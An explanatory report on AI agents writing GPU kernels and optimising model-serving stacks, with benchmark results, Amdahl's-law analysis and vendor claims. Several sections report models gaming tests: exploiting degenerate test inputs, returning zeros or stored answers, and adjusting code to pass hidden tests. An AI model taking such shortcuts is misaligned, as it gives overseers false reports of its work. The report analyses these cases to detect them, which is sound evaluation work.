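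The newest models still take shortcuts when the inputs allow it. *Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on writing GPU versions of 30 scientific programs, and the models couldn't see or edit the tests. One task was to find the shortest paths between all points in a network. Four models took advantage of the random test networks, which had so many links of length zero that every shortest path had length zero.

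In another task, five models replaced an exact method for solving equations with an iterative one that works well only for certain matrices. Zhang, Wu and colleagues recorded this as cheating, although that's debatable because the task description had promised matrices of that kind. Both shortcuts stopped working after the researchers switched to more realistic inputs.

### Wrong kernels that pass the tests

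An agent can also produce a wrong kernel by mistake. One of GPT-5.5's kernels calculated the variance of a group of numbers by subtracting the square of their mean from the mean of their squares. The formula is mathematically correct and needs fewer passes through memory than the safer method. But when the two terms are nearly equal, subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error. On the standard inputs, the kernel's error was below 0.0001, within the tolerance of 0.001. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues tripled the inputs, the error rose to 0.236.

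Zhang, Wu and colleagues looked for such mistakes in kernels that had already passed their tests. A language model reading the code flagged 77 suspected bugs in 67 solutions, and a separate agent reproduced 56 of them by running it. As a result, 28 solutions failed after all. Half gave wrong results, and the other half had faults such as crashing or hanging. Open-weight models had written 19 of the 28.

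Opus 5.5 lost one solution because the kernel hung on its 2.5-millionth call. Few tests make that many calls, but a model server soon would. If a kernel with the same flaw ran once in each of MiniMax M3's 60 layers, the server would hang after about 42,000 decode steps, or about 15 minutes at 22 milliseconds per step.

### Real speedups for a few input sizes

A kernel can be correct and honestly timed, yet fast only for the input sizes in the test. In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, Li, Khudia and Jin report that while they were developing Proteus, a kernel-writing system at the software company Databricks, one candidate kernel did well on the sizes the agent could see and poorly on others.

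Specialization is fine if the server uses the kernel only where it works well, and Proteus deliberately writes separate kernels for different sizes. For one operation in the model Qwen 3.5 122B, its best kernel for a batch of four was 1.6 times as fast as the existing one, and a different kernel was 1.5 times as fast for a batch of one. Across several operations, the new kernels ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as vLLM's best.

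But a speedup for one size is easy to mistake for a speedup of the whole operation. Suppose a new kernel is 1.6 times as fast for a size that takes up 30% of an operation's running time on a server. If the server uses the old kernel for every other size, the whole operation becomes only 1.13 times as fast.

### Are the kernels ready for production?

In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba took their test problems from a real serving fleet of more than 10,000 accelerators. They recorded which operations ran and at what sizes, then chose 30 operations with 440 combinations of sizes and settings. They weighted each operation by its share of the fleet's computing time, so attention counts far more than a rare operation.

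One study tested six agents on an unnamed non-Nvidia accelerator. The agents had to write in FlyDSL, a kernel language that hardly appears in the models' training data.

| Model | Correct results | Time spent in FlyDSL kernels | Speed relative to deployed kernels | Weighted share of the hardware bound reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 71.6% | 0.85 | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 78.5% | 0.99 | 5.9% |
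| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 43.8% | 0.19 | 4.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.5% | 40.1% | 0.33 | 4.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.2% | 38.6% | 0.33 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.3% | 36.4% | 0.12 | 1.2% |

No model beat the deployed kernels on the typical operation, even though the speed comparison leaves out incorrect results. Opus 4.7 came close, but it did much worse on operations limited by arithmetic, which take up much of the fleet's time. It typically reached 21% of the speed bound on operations limited by memory, but only 0.9% on those limited by arithmetic.

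The second column of figures shows that several models got correct results largely by calling PyTorch or the chip maker's existing kernels instead of writing their own. Users would get the right output, but a high correctness score is then weak evidence that the model can write kernels.

Of the 683 failures, 365 never compiled. Most of the other 318 were hard to notice, because 257 of them ran normally and returned an array of the right size and type with the wrong numbers in it.

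The results describe unaided agents in mid-2026 working in an unfamiliar language. When Yang and colleagues gave agents a more structured workflow with a profiler and a library of reference kernels, the resulting kernels overtook the deployed ones on two attention operations. The six models also didn't include GPT-6 Astra, which has since beaten a set of expert kernels on Nvidia's chips.

### The hardware bound as a plausibility test

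If a kernel's reported time is below the hardware bound, either the result is false or the bound is wrong. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel shows how one can apply this test without reading any code. The input consists of 4,096 × 393,216 numbers of four bytes each, or 6.4 GB. A real kernel has to read them all and write just as many results, so it moves 12.9 GB. An H200 GPU can move 4.8 terabytes per second, which gives a bound of

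12.9 GB ÷ 4,800 GB per second = 2.7 milliseconds.

The chip needs at least 2.7 milliseconds or so to move the data, so for the speedup of 374 to be real, PyTorch would have had to take at least about a second. It more likely took about 3 milliseconds, since it needs to read and write each number only once. A speedup of 374 would then mean a time of about 8 microseconds, in which the chip could move only 0.3% of the data.

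The test catches only speedups that exceed the baseline's headroom. If PyTorch did take 3 milliseconds, a false speedup of 1.1 would look plausible. Slow baselines let much larger false speedups pass. On KernelBench's medium-sized problems, where ordinary PyTorch had the most headroom, a kernel could skip most of its work and still take longer than the hardware's minimum time for the full problem.

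By late 2026, correct kernels often beat their bounds too. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found 103 that did so while keeping the original algorithm. In 66 of them, the bound was based on 32-bit arithmetic on the GPU's ordinary units, but the kernel used a narrower number format on faster units. Some of these kernels split each 32-bit number into two shorter parts and combined the results to recover the lost accuracy. The other 37 kept data on the chip between the steps of a simulation, whereas the bound was based on accessing main memory at every step.

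Changing the algorithm can have an even larger effect. On one simulation, Gemini 4 Neon's program ran 201 times as fast as the bound because it calculated the effect of all 662 time steps at once. This was legitimate because the task asked only for the final state, though a user who needed the intermediate states couldn't use it. The programs that exploited the zero-length paths ran 24 to 78 times as fast as their bound. The legitimate speedup exceeded its bound by more than the false ones did, and one could tell them apart only by inspecting the code and inputs.

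Yang and colleagues treat any result faster than the bound as an error in the evaluation. This helps keep false results out, but it could also exclude the best kernels.

### What the other checks miss

Proteus automatically flags speedups that exceed the GPU's physical limits, such as a factor of more than 100. Some false speedups were less extreme, so Li, Khudia and Jin needed further checks. One candidate seemed fast because it reused compiled code left over from an earlier attempt. Another replayed a recorded sequence of kernels while the baseline launched each kernel separately. Proteus now clears old compiled code, measures the candidate and the baseline in the same way, sometimes with several timers, and times the winners again. More timers don't help if a kernel returns a stored answer, because it really does run fast.

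Hidden tests can expose stored answers and narrow shortcuts, but only if they vary the conditions these depend on. In three KernelBench problems, the correct output is zero for every input, so a program that returns zeros without calculating anything passes every possible test of its output. The reported speedups for such programs are 30 to 200 times. Zhang, Yu and colleagues removed these problems. They also warn that an agent that learns which hidden tests it failed could adjust its code to pass them without fixing the underlying bug.

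Reading the code can catch some cheats that the tests miss. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had two language models review the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the stricter tests. Both models flagged the same six, of which four were cheats and two were legitimate. Four is a minimum, because a cheat that only one model flagged wouldn't have been counted. The four cheats disappeared when the kernel-writing model no longer saw the test inputs.

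OpenAI uses a tool called FpSan to help check the kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol writes for unintentional errors. Correct kernels can round differently, so a test that requires identical results would reject many of them, while one that allows small differences may accept a wrong kernel.

FpSan avoids rounding by temporarily changing the arithmetic. It converts each number into an integer by a fixed rule and replaces additions and multiplications with integer operations that wrap around at a maximum, like the hours on a clock. The results are useless as numbers, but they don't depend on the order of addition. If an optimized kernel and a simple reference do the same algebra, they give exactly the same output. A kernel that multiplies the wrong pair of numbers will almost certainly give a different output.

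cp4space's *Schanuel’s conjecture and the semantics of FPSan*, by one of the tool's developers, sets out when equivalent programs are sure to match. They may use addition, subtraction, multiplication and exponentials, and their sequence of operations mustn't depend on the input numbers. This covers matrix multiplication and most of attention. The proof also assumes Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory that the post describes as unsolved.

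FpSan removes rounding, so it can't measure rounding errors. Triton's official documentation, *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)*, therefore recommends ordinary numerical tests for accuracy, infinities and invalid values. FpSan also doesn't decode 4-bit numbers as the hardware does, and it can't replace a check for timing errors between parallel threads. It is designed to catch accidental mistakes, so an agent that tried to fool it might succeed.

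## How much do agents speed up a whole serving stack?

When existing engines already support a language model well, agents have usually made the whole serving stack less than twice as fast, and sometimes no faster. They have made it up to about six times as fast on unusual tasks, on less common chips, or on servers that performed badly to begin with. Agents often speed up single kernels by much larger factors, but each kernel takes up only part of the running time.

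### Amdahl's law

If one part of a program takes up a share *f* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the speedup of the whole program is

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s).

This is Amdahl's law. 1 − f is the time the change doesn't affect, and f ÷ s is the time the faster part still takes.

*AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) uses the formula to decide which of a model's kernels an agent should work on. If a kernel that takes 60% of the running time becomes 1.5 times as fast, the whole model becomes 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.4) = 1.25 times as fast. If the kernel takes only 5%, the same improvement makes the model 1 ÷ (0.95 + 0.033) = 1.02 times as fast. (The paper prints 1.03, which seems to be an error.) Even if the kernel took no time, the model would be only 2.5 times as fast in the first case and 1.05 times as fast in the second.

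Repeating the same improvement also speeds up the model less each time. After the change, the larger kernel takes up half of the shorter running time, so a second 1.5x speedup of that kernel speeds up the model by only 1.2x.

### Fast kernels in real models

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that kernels rewritten by agents ran 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast in isolation but made whole models at most 1.25 times as fast. Five agents, including Claude Code and Codex, rewrote 132 operations from 11 models on Nvidia's B200. The operations ranged from single steps to complete layers, and the models included language models, image generators and a protein-folding model. The baseline was strong because it used the kernels already in production software such as vLLM.

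Four of the agents achieved average speedups of 1.6× to 1.8× on single steps and 2.9× to 6.5× on complete layers. Oliaro and colleagues then put each agent's winning kernels into the full models and ran real requests. Only 22 of the 110 combinations of kernels and model worked without changes. After the researchers removed the kernels that caused failures, the average speedup of the whole models ranged from 0.96× to 1.25×, depending on the agent. The language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

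Amdahl's law can't fully explain such a small gain. If making kernels 1.6 times as fast makes a model only 1.06 times as fast, the law implies that those kernels took up only 15% of its running time, but kernels take up most of a language model's running time. One reason for the gap is that the averages count every operation equally, so a large speedup on a rare operation can raise the average even if the main matrix multiplications speed up only a little. Another is that some fast kernels had to be removed. Most removals with a known cause came from conflicts with PyTorch's compiler or from crashes on input sizes that the isolated tests hadn't included.

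Kernels that give correct results on their own can also give wrong results when combined. Of the agents' 71 winning layers, 26 gave wrong results when run on top of the same agent's smaller kernels. When the agents wrote the layers with those smaller kernels already in place, they produced 80 correct winners, compared with 45 with the first approach.

These failures changed which agent looked best. Claude Code made layers 4.74 times as fast, compared with 3.05 times for KDA, a system that adds planning and review steps to the same Claude model. In the full models, both achieved speedups of about 1.1 times, but KDA's kernels gave valid results in all 11 models and Claude Code's in only six.

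### A day of tuning with A2Optimizer

An agent can affect more of the running time if it is also allowed to change the engine's settings and code, as Lee and colleagues' system, A2Optimizer, is. Their company, a2sys, sells access to open-weight models and uses A2Optimizer on its own servers, so the vendor is reporting results for its own system.

One agent decides what to change, and up to eight others write code in parallel. A change can affect the settings (such as how to split the model across GPUs), a kernel, or the engine's code (such as its scheduler). Testing a change properly takes over an hour on the GPUs, so a simulator predicts the result in about four minutes on a CPU. The simulator combines measured kernel times with a model of how the engine schedules requests and manages its cache.

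Before the agents write any code, the simulator tries each setting separately, then combinations of those that helped. The main agent then looks for the kernels most worth optimizing, based on their share of the running time and how much faster they could run. A coding agent writes each new version, checks on a GPU that it gives correct results and updates the simulator to match. A2Optimizer normally accepts a change if it improves throughput or interactivity by more than 0.5% at some load and doesn't worsen either by more than 0.5% at any other load. After several changes, it tests them together on the GPUs and corrects the simulator's predictions.

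Agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 had 24 hours and a server with eight H100s, plus up to eight more GPUs for checking code. They started from vLLM with its recommended settings for each of four open-weight models. The workload was recorded coding-agent sessions for three of the models and short chats for the fourth, GPT-OSS-120B. With 32 requests in progress, throughput rose by a factor of 1.12 to 1.52 and interactivity by 1.31 to 1.77, with almost no change in accuracy.

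Most of the gain in throughput didn't depend on the simulator. Lee and colleagues also ran a simpler loop that tested every change on the GPUs, and after 24 hours A2Optimizer's throughput was only 6% to 11% higher than the loop's. On Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the simpler loop gained 5% in a day, and A2Optimizer passed that after 1.5 hours by choosing better settings.

Changes outside the kernels also produced a large part of the gain. In one run on GLM-5.3-Flash, four changes accounted for 42% of the throughput gained after the initial choice of settings. Most of them reduced CPU work, such as scheduling requests and launching kernels, so an agent that worked only on GPU code would have missed them.

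### How one model became five times as fast

The default GLM-5.3-Flash server, which slowed down sharply between 32 and 64 requests, shows how much a speedup depends on the baseline. The same piece of work gives three different speedups:

| Default server | Tuned server | Throughput before, tokens/s per GPU | Throughput after, tokens/s per GPU | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 requests | 32 requests | 81.9 | 124.8 | 1.52 |
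| 64 requests | 64 requests | 28.8 | 144.1 | 5.00 |
| 32 requests | 64 requests | 81.9 | 144.1 | 1.76 |

The fivefold figure is correct, but an operator could have avoided most of the problem by limiting the default server to 32 requests at a time. The last row compares the tuned server with the default server under that limit, so it's the better estimate of what the agents added for an operator with plenty of requests to serve. It may still be too high if the default server does best somewhere between 32 and 64 requests.

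New models on less common chips can have even weaker baselines. According to SemiAnalysis, AMD's engineers made DeepSeek V4 run more than 100 times as fast on AMD chips within 26 days of the model's release. AMD's software hadn't worked well with the model in the first few days.

### Servers written from scratch

Agents can also write a new serving system instead of improving an existing one. *VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a planning agent that keeps a list of possible improvements and chooses one for each round. A second agent writes the code, a third checks the answers and looks for cheating, and a fourth measures the speed. The agents start with an empty program but can consult a library of techniques taken from existing engines.

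After 60 rounds, the agents' system matched vLLM's throughput and time per token on a common setup, Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, and its time to first token was within 5% of vLLM's. Its throughput was 5% higher than that of SGLang, another widely used open-source engine. Matching the speed of a mature engine is impressive, but an operator already running vLLM would have gained almost nothing by switching.

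The large gains came from tasks that existing engines handle badly:

| Task | Baseline | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code with Qwen3-32B on an H100 | vLLM without speculative decoding | 5.95 |
| Answering questions with a shared 32,000-token prompt beginning, on an L4 | vLLM | 3.45 |
| Transcribing live speech on an L4 | vLLM with an added plugin | 1.69 |
| Writing structured data with Llama-3.1-8B on a MacBook | Plain token-by-token decoding | 2.6 |
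| Generating images with Show-o2 on a MacBook | The model's reference PyTorch code | 6.27 |
| Generating images with Show-o2 on an H100 | The model's reference PyTorch code | 1.27 |

Kamahori, Li and colleagues explain where each gain came from in *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe* (2026). An edited code file is usually almost the same as the original, so the agents' server uses the original as the draft for speculative decoding and doesn't have to generate one. An early version was 2.9 times as fast as plain vLLM and about as fast as vLLM with a draft model. The final version was 5.95 times as fast as plain vLLM, but would be only about twice as fast as vLLM with a draft model.

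The shared prompts went to Olmo-Hybrid-7B, a model in which some layers store a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of a growing KV cache. vLLM couldn't share these summaries between requests, so it processed the same 32,000 tokens again each time. The agents' server saves the summary once, at the point where the shared text ends. The agents' first six versions failed the accuracy check. The gain in speech transcription has a similar cause. The new server keeps its results for earlier audio and processes only the newest part.

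For structured data, the agents combined known methods. The required format often leaves only one possible next token, such as a bracket or a field name, so the server can insert it without running the model. This cut the time per answer from 22.1 to 16.9 seconds. Adding a small draft model reduced it to 9.3 seconds, and processing the prompt in larger chunks reduced it to 8.6.

The agents first made the image generator on the MacBook 2.4 times as fast by moving it to MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, and removing a redundant calculation. Storing results that didn't change between steps raised the speedup to about 3.5 times. The rest of the 6.27-fold speedup came from an approximation that skips part of the intended calculation. At each step, the model normally makes one prediction with the user's description and one without it, then combines them. The agents' version recalculates the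 second prediction only once every 16 steps. The final version took 15.5 seconds per image, close to the 14.5 seconds that Kamahori and colleagues estimate as the hardware's limit.

A later experiment used a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, on four AMD MI300A chips. It measured goodput, which is throughput that counts only if the server meets set limits on waiting times. The agents started with simple PyTorch code that produced 12.8 tokens per second and ended with a system about 175 times as fast. That system had 2.33 times the goodput of a version of SGLang that the researchers had adapted and tuned for these chips. After the same agents spent an equal amount of time improving SGLang, the new system had only 1.37 times SGLang's goodput. The agents had therefore raised SGLang's goodput by a factor of about 1.7, which is probably the most useful figure for an operator who wants to keep an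 existing engine.

Agents don't reliably succeed at building whole systems. *ServerBench* (2026) gave 11 AI models three such tasks each and measured the value of the tokens served per dollar of GPU cost. Of the 33 runs, 22 produced a system that passed verification, and 13 beat the strongest baseline. Claude Sonnet 5.5 achieved the best result, a 4.87-fold improvement over vLLM with a small Gemma model, so that figure shouldn't be taken as typical.

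### AMD's agents and the SGLang project

AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026) describes a system of agents that first measures a running server, then tries different settings, and rewrites kernels only where this could noticeably improve overall performance. With 64 requests in progress, it raised throughput by 25% for Kimi K2.6, 42% for MiniMax M3, 60% for Qwen3.5-27B and 96% for Qwen3-14B. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD lists gains of 47% and 108% from two different rewrites. These are all AMD's own figures, and the company has an interest in showing that software can make its chips faster.

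GEAK ranks kernels by multiplying their share of GPU time by the speedup that seems achievable. This correctly puts a 1.15-fold speedup of a kernel that takes 60% of the time ahead of a fivefold speedup of one that takes 2%. But it wrongly ranks a kernel that takes 60% of the time and can't be improved (a score of 0.6) above one that takes 20% and could run twice as fast (0.4). GEAK guards against ranking errors by testing the complete server after each change.

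The largest gains suggest that some of AMD's baselines were weak. For Qwen3-14B, the agents replaced the kernel that handled the main matrix multiplications. If the 96% gain came from that kernel alone, Amdahl's law implies that the old version took up at least 49% of the running time. If it took up only 49%, the new kernel would have had to take no time at all to produce that gain. The old kernel must therefore have been far from the best possible one for the chip.

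For MiniMax M3, the agents split blocks of 128 tokens into smaller pieces that suit AMD's matrix units better. They also bypassed those units for a calculation too narrow to use them well. These changes raised throughput on eight GPUs from 1,184 to 1,683 tokens per second, or about 210 per GPU. The server that engineers from AMD and Embedded LLM tuned for the same model produced 342 tokens per second per GPU on four GPUs, with the same number of requests per GPU. The two tests may have used different prompts, number formats or chips, but the comparison suggests GEAK's version still had room to improve.

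SGLang's developers also publish their own results. LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development* describes three new kernels for image and video models that they have added to the engine. The last column shows the share of the running time that the old kernel must have taken if Amdahl's law accounts for the whole gain:

| Model | Speedup of the kernel | Speedup of the whole model | Implied share of running time |
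|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 1.28 | 1.13 | 51% |
| Cosmos3 | 2.03 | 1.02 | 4% |
| LTX-2.3 | 1.11–1.13 | 1.03 | about 30% |

The kernel with the largest speedup had the smallest effect on its model. The implied shares of runtime for Qwen-Image and LTX-2.3 look too high, because both kernels do simple operations that normally take much less time than matrix multiplication and attention. The changes probably also saved time outside the kernels, for example by reducing launch overhead.

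Some of the project's larger gains for language models came without new kernels. With agents' help, the developers raised the throughput of Qwen3-Next on four H100s by 71%, mainly by using an existing method that lets the GPUs combine their partial results more efficiently. In another case, the router and the engine were both tokenizing the same text. Removing the duplicate work cut the wait for the first token by 29% for prompts of 60,000 tokens and by 41% for prompts of 125,000.

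People still choose the goals and decide whether a change is good enough to use. LMSYS warns that agents increase the number of plausible mistakes as well as the number of improvements, so careful review has become more important. The developers also lock the test workload before an agent starts, because an agent that can change it might solve an easier problem instead.

### Where the fourteenfold speedup comes from

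Lee and colleagues' statement that software alone raised the throughput of DeepSeek-R1 fourteenfold goes back to Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, an article from SemiAnalysis. It isn't an improvement over time. The article compares three ways of running the model on Nvidia's B300 GPUs, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers:

| Methods in use | Tokens per second per GPU |
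|---|---|
| None of the three below | about 1,000 |
| Wide expert parallelism and separate GPUs for prefill and decode | about 8,000 |
| Both of these and multi-token prediction | about 14,000 |

Wide expert parallelism spreads a mixture-of-experts model's sub-networks over a large group of GPUs. DeepSeek-R1 has about 670 billion weights, so each GPU stores about 84 billion if eight GPUs share a copy, but only about 21 billion if 32 do. Each GPU then has fewer weights to read and more memory left for users' caches. Multi-token prediction is a form of speculative decoding in which extra layers of the model guess the next few tokens. The developer has to train these layers together with the rest of the model, so an operator can't add them just by changing the serving software.

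The comparison therefore holds hardware fixed only in a loose sense. All three cases use the same type of GPU, but the faster setups need many GPUs with good network connections. A company that owns thousands of GPUs can regroup them, but someone with a single eight-GPU server can't.

The gain also seems to be mostly or entirely human work. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) thanks engineers at Nvidia and AMD and the developers of the main open-source engines for the software behind these benchmarks. Neither article credits agents with any part of the fourteenfold gain. An agent could greatly speed up a large cluster that lacked these methods by switching them on, but Patel and colleagues say the leading AI companies already use them.

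Patel and colleagues also measured how much performance on the same chips improved over time, and the gains were much smaller. DeepSeek-R1's throughput on AMD's newer chips almost doubled between December 2025 and January 2026. On Nvidia's B200, it doubled at some per-user speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. On the older H200, one well-tuned setup didn't improve in four months because it had been close to the chip's theoretical limit from the start.

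## What have AI companies' models done to their own serving costs?

OpenAI's figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol improved its own serving software enough for the same chips to do between 1.25 and about 1.44 times as much work. OpenAI has a commercial interest in these figures and doesn't say what it compared the new software with. Google reports smaller savings from an agent that runs on its Gemini models. Meta's agents have sped up advertising models rather than themselves, and Anthropic's most detailed results come from a hiring test.

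### How GPT-5.6 Sol changed its own serving stack

OpenAI published its account on July 29, 2026. Sol used Codex to work on the kernels, the draft model, load balancing and the engine's settings. OpenAI gives numbers only for the kernels and the draft model.

The kernel work cut the end-to-end cost of serving by 20%. Sol looked for calculations that the server could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, and it rewrote production kernels in Triton and Gluon, two GPU languages that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to write such kernels. On KernelGen 1P, an internal kernel-writing test, Sol scored 61.1%, compared with 29.3% for its predecessor GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026).

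Sol's work on its draft model raised "token-generation efficiency" by more than 15%. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It also started and monitored the training runs, and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable.

OpenAI balances load at several levels. Its servers first choose a region and chip type for each request, then one of many copies of the model, taking into account how busy each copy is and what it has cached. Within a copy, the software divides the work among GPUs and among the cores of each GPU. Sol analysed production traffic, found imbalances that people had overlooked and tested new routing rules. OpenAI says this "dramatically reduced" its costs but gives no figure.

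Sol generated and tested separate serving settings for different kinds of traffic. The best batch size, cache policy and division of the model among GPUs depend on prompt length, answer length and cache hit rate. Engineers had relied on broad rules because there were too many combinations to try by hand.

An earlier case gives a better idea of what load balancing can achieve, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) describes the old method as well as the new one. The server used to split every request on a GPU into a fixed number of chunks and spread them over the cores. Codex analysed several weeks of traffic and wrote rules that adapt the split to the requests, which made token generation over 20% faster.

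A fixed split wastes time when requests have histories of different lengths. Suppose a GPU with four cores handles one request with 30,000 tokens of history and another with 2,000. If the server cuts each request into two chunks, two cores get 15,000 tokens each and the other two get 1,000 each. The step lasts until the busiest cores finish, so the other two sit idle for most of it. With an even split, each core gets 8,000 tokens and the step takes little more than half as long, even though the kernels do their arithmetic no faster.

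### From percentages to a speedup

If the same work costs 20% less, the same money buys 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much of it. On fixed hardware, that amounts to a speedup of 1.25. If the draft model's 15% comes on top and applies to all of the work, the total is 1.25 × 1.15 = 1.44. ("More than 15%" could push this up slightly.)

The real total is probably lower, because a better draft model speeds up only decode. If decode accounts for 60% of the cost, a 15% gain there makes the whole server 1.08 times as fast, and the combined speedup is 1.36. The total could be lower still if OpenAI measures token-generation efficiency as tokens per pass of the main model. With four guesses per pass, raising the share of accepted guesses from 80% to about 87% would produce the 15% gain by that measure. A larger draft model could achieve that but lose part of the gain by taking longer to draft.

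A speedup of 1.25 from kernels is a lot for a large company's stack. If kernels account for 80% of the serving cost, they would have to run 1.33 times as fast on average. When Oliaro and colleagues put agents' kernels into language models running on production software, the models stayed within 6% of their original speed. OpenAI's agents had records of real traffic to work with and perhaps far more time, which may explain the difference. The kernels for a new model may also have been less efficient to begin with than those in vLLM, which had been tuned for a long time.

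### What OpenAI doesn't report

That last possibility is hard to assess without a baseline. OpenAI doesn't say whether the 20% is relative to a first working version of GPT-5.6's stack or to one that its engineers had already tuned for months. It also doesn't say whether users got their tokens at the same speed before and after, how long the work took, or how much GPU time the hundreds of experiments used. The July baseline may already include the load-balancing gain from April, so multiplying that gain in as well could count it twice.

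It is also unclear how much of the work people did. The July 29 account says Sol rewrote the kernels "autonomously". A day later, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) added that this happened "within a human-led process" and that the kernel work "helped reduce" the cost by 20%. Both descriptions could be true if people chose the targets and Sol did the engineering, but "helped reduce" leaves open whether other work contributed to the 20%.

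The prices OpenAI announced on the same day are inconclusive. The company cut the price of Luna, its smallest GPT-5.6 model, by 80% and the price of the mid-sized Terra by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged. A speedup of 1.44 lowers costs by only about 30%, so it can't fully explain Luna's 80% cut. The rest may come from load balancing, changes specific to Luna, or a decision to accept a lower margin.

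The Information had already reported a larger saving in June, in *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half*. Halving the cost is equivalent to a speedup of 2. If the gains that OpenAI later credited to Sol were part of that speedup, other changes must have contributed a factor of about 1.4, roughly as much as Sol's kernels and draft model together.

### Savings in the agent's own code

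An agent's harness is the program that connects the model to its tools and determines what text goes into each request. OpenAI's harness keeps the KV cache usable by adding new text only at the end, listing the tools in the same order every time, and leaving settings such as approval rules out of the tool descriptions. A user can therefore change a permission mid-session without invalidating the cache.

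OpenAI doesn't say how much this saves, but its prices allow an estimate. In July 2026, Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Input read from the cache cost a tenth of the input price, and new input written to it cost 1.25 times that price. The typical coding-agent request that Zhu and colleagues recorded, with 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new ones and a 214-token answer, would have cost about 7 cents. Without the cache, it would have cost about 61 cents. Prices may not reflect OpenAI's own costs, but a ratio of more than eight suggests that a careless harness edit that breaks caching could undo the gains from the kernels many times over.

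Rereading the history still makes up 83% of those 7 cents, so keeping the history short saves money. OpenAI's harness therefore adds the description of an outside tool or plugin to the prompt only when the agent needs it. For the same reason, it limits tool results to 10,000 tokens, though the model can ask to change the limit. Suppose an agent opens a 50,000-token log file early in a task and then makes 40 more requests. Without the limit, the extra 40,000 tokens would add about $1.05 to the bill, $0.25 to store them and $0.80 to reread them. With the limit, an agent that needs the rest of the file has to make another request to get it.

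Persistent connections save time rather than GPU work. The harness used to send the entire conversation with every request, and OpenAI's servers checked and tokenized all of it again. Yu and Nathan (2026) explain in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that the connection now stays open, so the server can keep the earlier conversation in memory and process only what is new. They report that agents' loops of requests and tool calls became 40% faster end to end, which is a speedup of 1.4 if the 40% refers to speed and 1.67 if it refers to time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports that the change cut the overhead of each round trip between harness and server by 80%, the overhead per token by 30% and the wait for the first token by 50%.

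Cutting overhead helps more when the model generates tokens faster. At 65 tokens per second, the speed that Yu and Nathan give for earlier flagship models, a 214-token answer takes 3.3 seconds. If each request also had a hypothetical half-second of overhead, cutting that overhead by 80% would make the request only 1.12 times as fast. At 1,000 tokens per second, which OpenAI reached by running a smaller model on Cerebras chips, the answer takes 0.2 seconds, and the same cut would make the request 2.3 times as fast. So the overhead was worth removing mainly because the hardware had changed.

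One of OpenAI's engineers produced the first prototype by running a Codex agent overnight. It removed nearly all of the repeated work, but outside developers would have had to rewrite their programs to use it. OpenAI's staff therefore went back to the familiar interface and spent two months building the version they first offered to customers.

Some of the time saved came from safety checks. In the new version, some harmful-content classifiers read only the new input each time instead of the full history, and the server handles billing while the next request is running. Neither change necessarily weakens the checks or the records, but both are examples of ordinary performance work on a serving stack changing code that monitors depend on.

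### What newer models have done

OpenAI's later publications add little about models improving their own serving. In September, Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) repeated the 20% and 15% figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had by then launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, with an updated harness, finishes tasks on a web-browsing test 1.9 times as fast as Sol did. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the speedup comes from the harness and how much from the model, which also solves tasks more efficiently. It gives no figure for any work by Astra on its own serving stack.

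Astra has, however, written inference kernels for other models. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a chip that OpenAI designed for inference. With Astra's help, OpenAI's engineers got three open-weight models running fast on the chip within two months. For selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of GPT-OSS, an OpenAI open-weight model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

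These numbers are for parts of a model, and OpenAI chose which parts to report. The chip was also new, so agents had more left to optimize, but a company that keeps introducing chips will often have a new one to optimize for. In August, OpenAI planned to begin using Jalapeño by the end of 2026.

### Google's AlphaEvolve

Google has a longer record with AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests them and builds on the best. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made a matrix-multiplication kernel used in Gemini's training 23% faster by dividing large matrices into better-sized pieces, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, this implies that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time.

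*Google’s AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* describes the 23% as an average gain over rules that experts had designed, so the baseline was strong. But the 1% saving was in training, and it didn't lower the cost of serving Gemini.

In a result more directly relevant to inference, AlphaEvolve made an implementation of FlashAttention, the expert-written attention kernel, up to 32.5% faster by editing low-level GPU instructions that people normally leave to a compiler. If attention took 30% of a server's time, a 32.5% speedup would make the server about 8% faster overall.

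AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle, and better assignments leave less capacity unused for this kind of reason. Google Cloud puts the average gain at 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. That is a speedup of only 1.007, but it applies to everything Google runs and requires no new chips.

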